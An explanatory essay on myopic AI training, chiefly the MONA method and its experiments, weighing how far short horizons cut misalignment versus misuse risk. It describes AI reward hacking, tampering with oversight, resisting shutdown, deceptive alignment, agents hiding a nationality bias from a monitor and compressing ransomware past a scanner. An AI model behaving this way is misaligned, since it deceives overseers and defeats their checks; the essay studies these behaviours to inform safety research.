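# Why Myopic AI Designs Reduce Misalignment Risk but Leave Misuse Risk Largely in Place

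## What myopic AI, misalignment and misuse mean

A myopic AI is a system that aims only to complete its current task and gives no weight to what happens afterwards. AI safety researchers became interested in the idea because many of the outcomes that worry them most involve a system that behaves well for a while in order to get something later. A myopic system has no such reason to deceive its developers or to gather money and influence. But it may still be very capable, and a person can use it to cause harm.

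Suppose the administrator of a hospital network gives its configuration to a short-sighted assistant that is good at computer security and asks where an intruder could get in. The assistant lists the weak points, and the administrator fixes them. An extortionist who has stolen a copy of another hospital's configuration then asks the same question, gets a similar list, and uses it to lock the patient records and demand payment. The assistant had no plans for either hospital. The extortionist did all the planning for the attack, chose the target, persisted and collected the money.

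Developers can train a myopic assistant to refuse harmful requests, but refusal fits a little awkwardly with myopia. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that a company wants its model to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb will not go off for a decade. The company cares about harm that far ahead, but a fully myopic model does not, so its refusal has to rest on something more immediate, such as training that penalised the answer itself.

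### Steps, episodes and horizons

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. A *step* is one action followed by a reward or a response from the environment. A step might be a single reply for a chatbot, or one command and the computer's output for an agent that writes software. An *episode* is the full run of steps over which developers train or score the system.

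The *horizon* is how far into the future rewards count. Developers often set it with a *discount factor*, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its value, and one fifty steps away counts for about half of one percent. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, which is full myopia.

A myopic agent's cut-off can fall at the end of each step or at the end of the episode, and the difference matters a good deal. An agent that is myopic only about what follows the episode can still work for hours, retry after failures and prepare at step 3 for step 300, as long as the benefit comes before the episode ends. An agent that is myopic about each step has no reason of its own to prepare for later steps. The episode cut-off is enough to address fears of an AI that bides its time through training,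 because those fears concern aims that extend past the episode. The best-known recent training method uses the stricter, per-step cut-off.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", studies that method. In one of its test cases, an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It is rewarded for writing correct tests and then for writing a program that passes them. An agent with a two-step horizon can do well by writing correct but trivially easy tests and then a poor program that passes. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designer would reject. It is multi-step because the agent needs both the easy tests and the poor program. If training at each step counts only that step's reward, the program's reward does not affect how the agent learns to write tests. The agent can also cheat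 in one step, by writing a program that recognises the expected test cases and returns stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not address this.

An agent with no foresight would do poorly on a long project, and *non-myopic approval* is meant to fix this. The *overseer*, the person or system whose judgement supplies the reward, scores each action by how useful they expect it to be later, without waiting to see the outcome. This lets a myopic agent contribute to long plans, because the overseer supplies the foresight. But nothing guarantees that the person directing the agent once it is in use means well.

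### Training for myopia and getting it

*Myopic training* rewards a system only for near-term results. Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, distinguish it from *myopic cognition*, in which the system itself cares only about the near term. They say that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and that nobody yet has a precise account of what myopic cognition is.

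Xu and Hubinger's working example is a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. If an agent holds back to get more reward later, Xu and Hubinger treat this as a simple model of deception, in which an AI behaves well in training, against its own preferences, so that it can act on them afterwards. But an agent could also hold back because its goal in the current episode is to leave the button alone. That agent is perfectly myopic and behaves just like the deceiver. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that a system is myopic never settles whether it is safe. Xu and Hubinger doubted that such contrived goals would matter much in practice, which seems right, though they remain logically possible.

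The evidence on how far short-term training yields short-term aims is mixed. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman offer a reassuring example in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. Developers trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to predict the next small piece of a text. If it had instead come to maximise its total score over a long passage of its own writing, it could have printed "blah" over and over. The first few would score badly, but after ten or so each further "blah" is easy to predict. GPT-3 did not do this. The example is fair, but it concerns a model with almost no training beyond next-word prediction, and developers now also train models on tasks with much longer horizons. Farquhar and colleagues warn that myopic training only removes an incentive. If developers succeed in giving a model a stable character, that character might pursue multi-step hacks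 that no reward encouraged.

### Who or what drives the harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of non-physical work. Misalignment and misuse are two of the paper's four risk areas, which differ by where the harm starts.

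| Risk area | What happens | What drives the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the AI cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure with an AI's help |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary | An AI gives answers that survive checking and that it knows to be false |
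| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | The world is complex | An agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture | AI systems gradually take over political and economic decisions |

Misalignment and misuse overlap. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which would be both. Calling an AI an "adversary" also need not imply malice. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cautions that when models deceive or do harm in stress tests, it does not mean that deployed models have malicious objectives.

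Shah and colleagues also use "knowingly" broadly. They count harm as misalignment whenever its cause lies somewhere in the system or its training, even if the system could not put that cause into words. On this definition, a program that rejects loan applicants from minority groups because of a learned bias is misaligned. So is an assistant that flatters users. They describe a study in which a model's verdict on an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80 percent of the time. Neither system is planning anything, so making it myopic would not fix the problem. By contrast, if an AI tells a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, and it had no way of knowing that, the harm is a mistake rather than misalignment.

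Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment with short-horizon goals, which they regard as easier to spot and fix, from misalignment with long-horizon goals, which they think could cause severe harm. They are most concerned about *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI pursues a long-horizon goal that it knows its developers do not share and deliberately disempowers people to reach it. Because this definition requires a long-horizon goal, a truly myopic AI could not be deceptively aligned.

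Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, because testing and ordinary safety engineering work well when nobody is trying to defeat them. They make exceptions for military uses and for research that accidentally leads to a dangerous technology. Their definition of a mistake excludes harm the user asked for but includes harm that results from a careless instruction.

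### What a catastrophe needs

Any catastrophe that happens through an AI system needs four things. The first is an intention to do harm, or an error. The second is *persistence*, which means sticking to the goal, checking results, retrying what failed and going on to the next stage. The third is competence, the knowledge and skill to make each stage work. The fourth is access to means such as materials, money, accounts or control of machines. The division is rough, since a persistent actor can often acquire the means along the way, and a single error with enough power behind it may need hardly any persistence. It is useful because each of the four can come from the AI or from a person.

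Myopia affects only the intention and persistence that the AI itself would have supplied. Barak and Edelman's examples of what an AI takeover would involve include founding many companies to raise funds, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories undetected. An AI would carry out such a programme for its own ends only if it gave weight to distant results. A myopic AI gives them none, so it has no reason to start or continue. It can still have harmful aims that it can achieve at once, like the flattery and the stored test answers.

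Myopia is meant to change an AI's intent, not its competence or access. Training for short horizons may reduce ability somewhat, since an agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate will miss strategies that work but that its overseer would not have expected to, but nobody proposes myopia as a way of making AI incompetent. Access depends on permissions and security. Myopia also doesn't prevent errors. Xu and Hubinger imagine a myopic agent whose only aim is to imitate people. It sees someone buying paperclips, concludes that people acquire paperclips, and starts converting the universe into them. The agent's intentions are fine, but it is bad at working out what people do, and Xu and Hubinger say that myopia helps only with intent.

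In the hospital case, the extortionist supplied the intention, the persistence and the stolen file. The assistant contributed competence, which is best measured by *uplift*, how much the AI raised his chance of success compared with the other tools he had. Making the assistant myopic would not remove the intention or the persistence, because those came from the extortionist. However, Shah and colleagues list giving a single user a large workforce among the ways AI could worsen misuse, and that workforce would supply persistence on the user's behalf. An agent that cannot keep a long job going without supervision is less useful to such a user, so myopia might also remove some misuse risk.

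### The claim and its two open questions

The claim is that myopic design removes much of the risk from misalignment but leaves most of the risk from misuse. Barak and Edelman come closest to making it. They argue that AI systems with only short-term goals cannot by design have the goal of taking over the world, though such systems may carry many other risks and people will use AI for ill as well as good. They then set human uses aside and do not compare the size of the two risks. Shah and colleagues support the claim indirectly. They list myopic training among their defences against misalignment, while their measures against misuse consist largely of keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. Carlsmith considers short-horizon systems quite a bit safer than long-horizon ones, but still thinks it is right to worry that someone could fairly easily turn a short-horizon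 system into a dangerous long-term optimiser. He adds that aligned AI is also open to dangerous use, which is a different problem from having dangerous goals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take that last point much further, though they discuss alignment in general, not myopia. They argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. They also argue that some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid increasing it. Myopia seems to be one such approach, since it removes a motive for misaligned behavior without obviously making a system more likely to help criminals, but this is a conjecture.

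The claim's practical importance depends on the *motive share*, the fraction of estimated catastrophic risk that requires an AI to have harmful aims of its own that extend beyond the current episode. If the share is large, myopia could in principle greatly reduce the total risk, but if most of the risk comes from people with bad intentions or from errors, even perfect myopia would barely reduce it.

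It is also uncertain whether myopia delivers the benefit its supporters expect within that share. One reason for doubt is the gap between myopic training and myopic cognition. Another is that the threat may be smaller than it looks. In 2025 Shah and colleagues rated the chance of training accidentally producing undesirable long-horizon goals as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and said they had not yet observed it. If this is very unlikely, a safeguard against it removes little risk. Myopia also helps only if developers use it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend their own method for the systems of the day, because the downside risks from those systems were still limited. Carlsmith expects strong pressure against myopia, since people want AI that will work towards things like a company's profits a year from now.

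## How a short horizon removes the motive for misaligned behaviour

An AI that disables its own monitoring has to put in effort before it gains any freedom, and one that feigns good behaviour throughout training has to put off what it would rather do. A myopic AI would still face the effort and delay, but it doesn't value the later benefits, so it has no motive for either behaviour.

### Reward now and reward later

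At each step i of an episode, a reinforcement learning agent takes an action and receives a reward, rᵢ. Ordinary training pushes the agent towards the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ is the discount factor, rᵢ₊₁ is the reward one step later, rᵢ₊₂ the reward two steps later, and so on to the end of the episode. "Expected" means averaged over the ways events could unfold, given how the agent itself will go on acting. This is how planning gets in, because an action that earns little can still score well if it sets up a later action that earns a lot.

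Full myopia sets γ to 0. Every term after the first disappears, and the agent maximises only rᵢ.

Suppose an agent acts for three steps. Honest work earns 1 at each step. The agent can instead spend the first step tampering with its oversight, say by disabling the check that its work has to pass. That earns 0 at the first step and 3 at each of the next two. With a discount factor of γ, the totals are 1 + γ + γ² for honest work and 3γ + 3γ² for tampering, so tampering earns more when 2γ + 2γ² is greater than 1, or when γ is above about 0.37.

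| γ | Honest work | Tampering | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Honest work |
| 0.3 | 1.39 | 1.17 | Honest work |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 | Tampering |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 5.13 | Tampering |

The threshold depends on the size of the later rewards. If tampering yielded a reward of 100 at each later step instead of 3, it would be the better choice at any γ above about 0.01. An AI that gained control of its own reward might expect very large rewards, so a low but nonzero discount factor offers little protection. At γ = 0, the size of later rewards makes no difference.

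Developers can also use a sharp cut-off instead of a gradual discount. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of their method that counts rewards over the next M steps and ignores any later ones. How safe this is depends on the length of the cut-off. If the agent in the example counted one extra step at full value, it would get 2 from honest work and 3 from tampering.

Myopia makes an agent indifferent to the future, but it doesn't make the agent careful. If honesty earned a reward of 1 at the first step and tampering earned 1.1, a fully myopic agent would tamper. If both earned 1, the objective would not favour honesty.

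### Power, shutdown and deception

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, start from the Instrumental Convergence Thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any goal is likely to seek power because power makes most goals easier to reach. For an agent that maximises reward, the extreme case is to take over the process that hands out its reward, neutralise anyone who might interfere, and collect the maximum for the rest of its existence. The agent gives up reward while it gathers resources, then gets it back many times over once it is in control. A fully myopic agent values only the current step's reward, so it has no use for power that arrives later.

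The same arithmetic applies to shutdown. Suppose the developers plan to switch off the agent in the example after its first step. If it accepts this, it gets a reward of 1. If it spends the first step preventing the shutdown, it gets 0 for that step and then two more steps of reward for honest work, which are worth 1.71 at γ = 0.9. Resisting is therefore better even for an agent that plans only honest work. At γ = 0, resisting is worth 0 and accepting is worth 1. An agent that ignores only rewards after the episode has no incentive to resist being switched off when the episode ends, but a shutdown halfway through would deprive it of reward that it still values.

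Carlsmith lists three requirements for deceptive alignment, which he calls scheming. The model has to understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards. It has to care about consequences after the episode ends. And it has to conclude that scoring well now is a good way to gain power, for itself or other AIs, that will help bring about those consequences. A myopic model may well meet the first requirement, since knowing about training is useful for many tasks. It fails the second by definition. It therefore fails the third too, because it has no later goal for the power to serve.

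Carlsmith points out that a model which cares only about reward in the current episode can still fake good behaviour, or even try to escape, if that would raise its reward before the episode ends. This becomes more likely as episodes get longer. But such a model has no reason to keep up the pretence from one episode to the next while it waits for a chance to act.

### Approval in place of foresight

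An agent with γ = 0 doesn't prepare for good outcomes either, which is why MONA adds the overseer's approval. At each step the agent maximises

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the instantaneous reward for the action and rᴬ is the approval reward. Neither term contains the rewards that the agent will actually collect later.

In the three-step example, a MONA agent that tampers at step one gets a reward of 0 plus whatever the overseer thinks disabling the check is worth. If the overseer thinks it is worth nothing, the agent does the honest work, even though tampering would have led to two later rewards of 3.

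The approval must reflect what the overseer thinks is good, not a forecast of the agent's score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward that an optimal agent would go on to collect, MONA produces an optimal agent. They offer this as evidence that MONA need not make a system much less capable, but it also shows how MONA can fail. An overseer who forecast scores perfectly and based approval on them would rate tampering at 5.13 and honest work at 2.71, so the agent would tamper again. Farquhar and colleagues see a version of this danger in using a prediction market as the overseer, since traders could correctly predict a high score without mentioning that the agent would get it by cheating.

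Relying on the overseer's understanding can rule out good actions that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have had great difficulty producing this move, because the overseer would not have understood its purpose in time to approve it.

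Their Theorem 3.1 formalises the safety argument using a diagram in which arrows run from the agent's action to the states it influences, and from those states to rewards. An agent has a *control incentive* over something in the diagram if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. Everitt and colleagues had already shown that this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximising.

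For an ordinary agent, causal paths lead from the present action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. A MONA agent maximises only its two present rewards, rᴵ and rᴬ, and the paths to these run only through the present state. By Theorem 3.1, it therefore has a control incentive over the state its action affects at this step and over those two rewards, but not over any later state or reward.

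The theorem depends on approval being independent of what happens later. If the overseer waited to see the results before approving, later states would affect rᴬ, and the agent would again have a reason to control them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat the use of real outcomes as the main thing to avoid. At the extreme, where the overseer plays out the whole episode and scores it as usual, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. The theorem also does not remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval it receives now, for instance by making a human rater think an action will turn out well when it won't.

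Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers then train the agent against the scanner in the ordinary way, it may learn to compress the code to evade it. A MONA agent would not learn this, because compressed code looks no better to the overseer than uncompressed code, even if the overseer has never thought about compression. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which replicates and extends an original MONA experiment, explains why the method needs both parts. A short-sighted agent can still stumble on a hack that is rewarded immediately, and an agent that plans over many steps can influence the approval itself.

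### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter had earlier proposed a different design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It lets the agent plan across a whole episode but uses a physical barrier to keep anything outside from affecting its rewards before the episode ends. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn 0 reward.

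The agent could persuade the operator to do something in the outside world, but the operator can't do it until the door is open. By then the agent has received all the reward it cares about. Gaining power outside is therefore useless to it, however intelligent it is. The agent does have a small reason to keep the operator from leaving early, since an early exit forfeits reward, but any influence it seeks for that purpose stays inside the room.

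This intuitive argument assumes that the agent understands its situation correctly, but Cohen and colleagues found a subtle way it might not. The agent has to learn how the world produces its rewards, and it might come to believe that its reward is whatever number ends up stored in a certain memory cell, rather than the number the operator typed. Both beliefs fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent with the mistaken belief might trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that alters the cell.

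Cohen and colleagues respond by making the agent favour models of the world that use little memory to predict an episode. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks how the outside world reacts. If this holds for all sufficiently accurate models, their Theorem 5 shows that the agent eventually settles permanently on models in which outside events cannot affect its current rewards, with a probability that approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe. They also prove that the agent comes to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over for some episodes while it learns.

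The result is theoretical. The agent has to consider an enormous class of possible worlds, including the true one, and Cohen and colleagues say that the algorithm is not remotely tractable. The memory assumption is plausible but unproven, and the guarantee covers only the long run. The agent is also rewarded for answers that convince the operator, even if they are wrong. Cohen and colleagues regard this kind of deception as a nuisance that people can fix by trial and error, because it doesn't threaten anyone outside. That seems fair about the agent's own ambitions, but it is less reassuring if the operator goes out and acts on a wrong answer about something dangerous.

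### Short-term training, long-term aims

These arguments describe what an objective rewards, but a trained system may learn a different goal. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal "get gold coins in the next ten minutes" or "get gold coins over all time". If it never has a chance to trade coins now for coins later, both goals earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the short-term one.

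There is some reason to expect a model's horizon to be longer than its training episode, because goals don't usually have a time limit. A model that learns to want its maths problem solved may still want it solved after its five minutes are up. A model may also have no clear sense of calendar time during training and instead count something like keystrokes or simulated moves, so a limit it learned there could correspond to an unexpected length of time in the real world. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode more likely.

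The main reply is that training penalises long-term aims whenever they reduce short-term reward. If the model spends its five minutes writing an open letter urging humanity to solve the problem within a century, it scores badly and training discourages this. Developers can do this deliberately, by offering the gold-coin model fewer coins now for more coins later and training against it whenever it accepts. This should work quite well until the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with long-term aims can recognise the test and decline the offer to protect those aims. Carlsmith therefore stresses doing this work early and detecting when the model gains this understanding.

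Another worry is that training might extend a model's goals further into the future, because a schemer would score better than the original model. Carlsmith doubts that this would be easy, since training makes tiny changes and each has to improve the score. He compares the model to a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny adjustment to the man's brain would make him devoted to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what many small changes can achieve are often wrong.

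Training may also be less myopic than it looks. Carlsmith distinguishes the period that developers call an episode from the period whose consequences influence the training updates. He describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent could each day take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. A myopic learner should take the point, and agents trained with a basic form of policy gradients, a common family of methods that directly reinforce actions that earned more, did so. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, gave the points away almost 90 percent of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from future days. Carlsmith tentatively explains that agents that often gave points away also tended to have received them, which raised the average reward recorded for giving. A training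 method described as myopic may therefore not produce myopic agents, but people can run this sort of test on their own method before relying on it.

The non-myopic approval that makes MONA useful may also give the agent long-term aims. Carlsmith considers a company that immediately rewards a model for actions that look good for long-run profit. If the company judges well enough, the best way to earn the reward may be to actually pursue long-run profit. Non-myopic approval is a reward of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues can reply that training would reinforce only plans that make sense to the overseer, since opaque plans earn no extra approval and probably lose some reward. This usefully limits the plans the agent learns, but it doesn't show that the agent's aims end with the current step, and an agent that wants profit next year has a reason to avoid being shut down before then.

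Evidence on what current training instils is still early. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader. This difference tended to grow over the training run, while the influence of the other authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero.

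This is mildly encouraging for myopia, since it suggests that reinforcement learning draws a model's behaviour towards whatever it believes will earn reward, and a model that wants only the reward for its current task has short-term aims. But Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from a deceptively aligned one, which seeks approval to protect some other goal.

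### A character that outlasts the task

Developers may also deliberately give a model long-term aims by giving it a stable character, a risk that Farquhar and colleagues warn about and credit to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. A model trained to care about its users, for example, could care about how they are doing next month and prepare for it in ways its overseer would not have approved.

Myopic training still discourages preparation that reduces immediate reward. In the three-step example, an agent with a disposition to tamper would lose a point at the first step every time, so training would gradually weaken the habit. Training would not discourage preparation that loses no immediate reward, or preparation that the agent has occasion for only after training ends.

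Developers can also choose a character whose commitments concern its acts and not their results. Carlsmith notes that a model might care that its answer is honest without caring about anything the answer later causes. Such a model could have a firm and recognisable character and still have no use for power or for staying in operation. But people also want assistants that care how things turn out, and it's hard to see how a model could do that with no horizon.

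### Reasoning past the cut-off

Even a system that cares only about the present could, in theory, act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* returns to the button that earns an agent 1 point now and takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. Suppose the agent believes that its predecessor reasons exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor presumably pressed too and took 10 points from it. If it refrains, its predecessor presumably refrained too, so it ends up 9 points better off in the current episode, which is all it cares about.

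Uncertainty can have a similar effect. If pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that thinks it has more than a 10 percent chance of already being past that step should refrain out of self-interest. An agent that is unsure whether it is in training or in real use could reason its way into deception in the same way.

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building agents whose decision-making is deliberately limited so that they would never accept such bargains or doubt which step they are at. Nobody knows how to guarantee this, but the policy-gradient agents in the experiment by Krueger and colleagues learned to take the point, which suggests that common training methods discourage cooperation between steps. However, those agents were very simple, and the argument concerns systems that reason about their own reasoning.

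### When one step is long enough to plan in

Myopia does not remove the motive for misaligned behaviour that is rewarded within a single step. If the three steps of the earlier example became a single action, with one reward at the end, honest work would earn 3 and tampering would earn 6, so the agent would prefer tampering at every value of γ, including 0. A step can be long in practice, since an agent could write a large program before any reward or response arrives. A sufficiently capable system could also do serious damage in one short step.

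Farquhar and colleagues reply that developers should keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately, and safely below the size an agent would need to have an unacceptably dangerous effect. They also argue, as a practical point rather than a guarantee, that people can usually detect and prevent one-step cheating more easily than cheating spread over many steps. The advice is sensible for agents whose abilities people understand. For strongly superhuman systems, they say, steps may have to be very small, and it is uncertain how small.

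## What experiments with myopic training show

Most of the direct evidence on myopic training comes from the experiments that introduced MONA. Farquhar and colleagues built three settings in which an agent could raise its score by cheating over several steps, and compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in each. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards reinforced earlier actions.

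| Setting | Task | What the developers want | What earns the most reward | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven coding | Write tests, then a program that passes them | Thorough tests and a working program | Easy tests and a program that only passes those | 2 steps |
| Loan decisions | Summarise an application, then decide from the summary | Decisions that ignore nationality | Decisions that use nationality | 2 steps |
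| Camera Dropbox | Push boxes into a hole on a small grid | One box in the hole | Two boxes in the hole, with the camera blocked | Up to 50 steps |

The agent in the coding and loan settings was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. Camera Dropbox is a toy world with a much simpler agent.

### Tests and programs

In the coding setting, a second copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the agent's tests. Its instructions were to check whether each test was valid and correct, but not how much of the problem the tests covered. The agent then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues used a separate set of high-quality tests, held out of training, to measure whether the programs worked.

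The researchers trained ten ordinary agents and ten MONA agents. The ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on tests the agents wrote themselves, but lower on held-out tests. After about 500 rounds of training, an ordinary agent would typically submit the same trivial test ten times, along with an incorrect program that passed it. The MONA agents kept improving and were writing competent programs by then. They had also tried the easy-test strategy during training, so a failure to discover it does not explain why they avoided it.

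The improvement on the held-out tests depended partly on an artificial handicap. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, which left training some room to improve it. Without that instruction, MONA taught the agent nothing new, but ordinary training still taught it to cheat. The finding that ordinary training made the agent cheat and MONA did not is more robust than the improvement on the held-out tests.

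Daniel Filan, who interviewed the MONA researcher David Lindner on his podcast AXRP in 2025, doubted that myopia alone explained the results. If easy tests and thorough tests earn the same reward at the first step, a myopic agent has no reason to write thorough ones, and what it learns depends on what it happens to try first. Lindner agreed that the grader probably gave slightly higher rewards to more thorough tests, despite its instructions, and said the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. But he noted that the ordinary agents had the same grader and cheated anyway. He also thought a human overseer would find it odd to see the same test repeatedly.

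MONA seems to have removed the pressure to write easy tests, but the grader's mild preference probably helped the agents write good ones. A real overseer would need a similar preference, even if they couldn't say exactly what was wrong with the alternative.

### Loan decisions

Farquhar and colleagues generated loan applications with invented details and labelled each one "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then reversed 30 percent of the labels at random, and made every applicant now labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant now labelled "reject" English. Cash flow therefore predicted the right answer 70 percent of the time, and nationality predicted it 100 percent of the time. The agent received a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

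The agent wrote a summary of each application and then made its decision from the summary alone. A monitor, again a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, read the summary and penalised any reference to nationality, even an indirect one.

In five training runs with each method, the ordinary agents came close to a perfect score, which they could not have done without using nationality. The monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, with equally low penalties. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply while the MONA agents' scores barely moved. This showed that only the ordinary agents had been using nationality, and they had done so covertly.

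The monitor mattered little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its reward, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention it before the experiment, and that this tendency shaped what it learned. A preliminary study, *Do models say what they learn?*, trained a smaller chat model to adopt simple biases in loan decisions, such as approving all Canadian applicants. That model also rarely gave the applicant's nationality or gender as a reason. The study did not test MONA, but it suggests that this covert bias isn't limited to Gemini.

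### A longer horizon on a small grid

Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox to vary the horizon, which was harder to do with language models. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, so an honest agent earns the reward for only one box. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalty totals at most 0.5, which is less than the 1 earned for the second box. Cheating therefore earns more whenever the agent has time for it.

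The researchers computed the best strategy for getting exactly one box in the hole, then approved each action according to how well that strategy would do from the resulting position. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block it.

They also added random errors to the approval, to imitate a less perceptive overseer. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors there was some horizon at which it performed well and did not cheat. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it avoided cheating better than it did with very inaccurate approval, so poor approval can be worse for safety than none.

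The safe horizon also depends on how hard it is to cheat. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it began to cheat. This is reassuring only if developers know how many steps the easiest way of cheating takes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in practice developers will not know this and will have to guess cautiously.

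Most of these results come from exact calculation, which is possible because the world is small. When the researchers trained a neural network instead, MONA again led to one box and ordinary training to a blocked camera, on average over ten runs. They also started MONA training from a network that always cheated, and the network stopped cheating in each of three runs. This partly answers Filan, because these agents' good behaviour can't be due to what they happened to try first. But the approval came from a perfect strategy for the intended task, which no human overseer has.

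### Approval that depends on results

In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried to make approval more accurate by checking what an action leads to. Each time the agent wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, made a decision from it. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent therefore had nothing to gain from cooperating with its later self.

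The agent still learned to cheat by writing summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality once again changed the outcome. The agent continued to optimise only one step, but the approval for that step now included the reward from cheating at the next.

A related test helps explain this. The researchers gave the frozen model summaries from an ordinary agent at different points in its training and compared the frozen model's decisions with the agent's. The frozen model did nearly as well as the agent early in training, but the agent did clearly better later. They infer that the ordinary agent first found a way of cheating that needed little cooperation between its two steps, then one that needed more cooperation and earned more reward. Approval based on simulated results can reward the first kind of cheating, even though the agent's horizon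 is a single step.

This is the practical reason that approval must depend on how good an action looks to the overseer and not on what it causes. The safest version approves only actions that would help the overseer finish the task personally, though this excludes any plan that the overseer could understand but not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful an action will be, without watching what the agent does next. Their main experiments used this kind of approval.

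The rule may leave some room for checking. In the comments on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's online summary of the work, a team member said that the overseer of a computer-using agent could probably see the immediate effect of each action. That seemed safe to him, and it would prevent some simple errors, such as approving a click on the wrong link.

### What MONA gives up

In all three settings, MONA agents earned less measured reward than ordinary agents. They scored lower on their own tests, got about 0.4 instead of nearly 1 on loans, and pushed in one box instead of two. But the researchers designed each setting so that the additional reward came from cheating. Developers would care about losing good but unfamiliar strategies like AlphaGo's Move 37, and the experiments provide little evidence about that loss.

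Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in one idealised case, MONA's loss of performance is limited. If approval for an action equals the reward a human expert would go on to earn after it, and training works perfectly, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better than an agent that imitates the expert because it can choose a better action at each step. Ordinary training can still achieve more when the reward is trustworthy.

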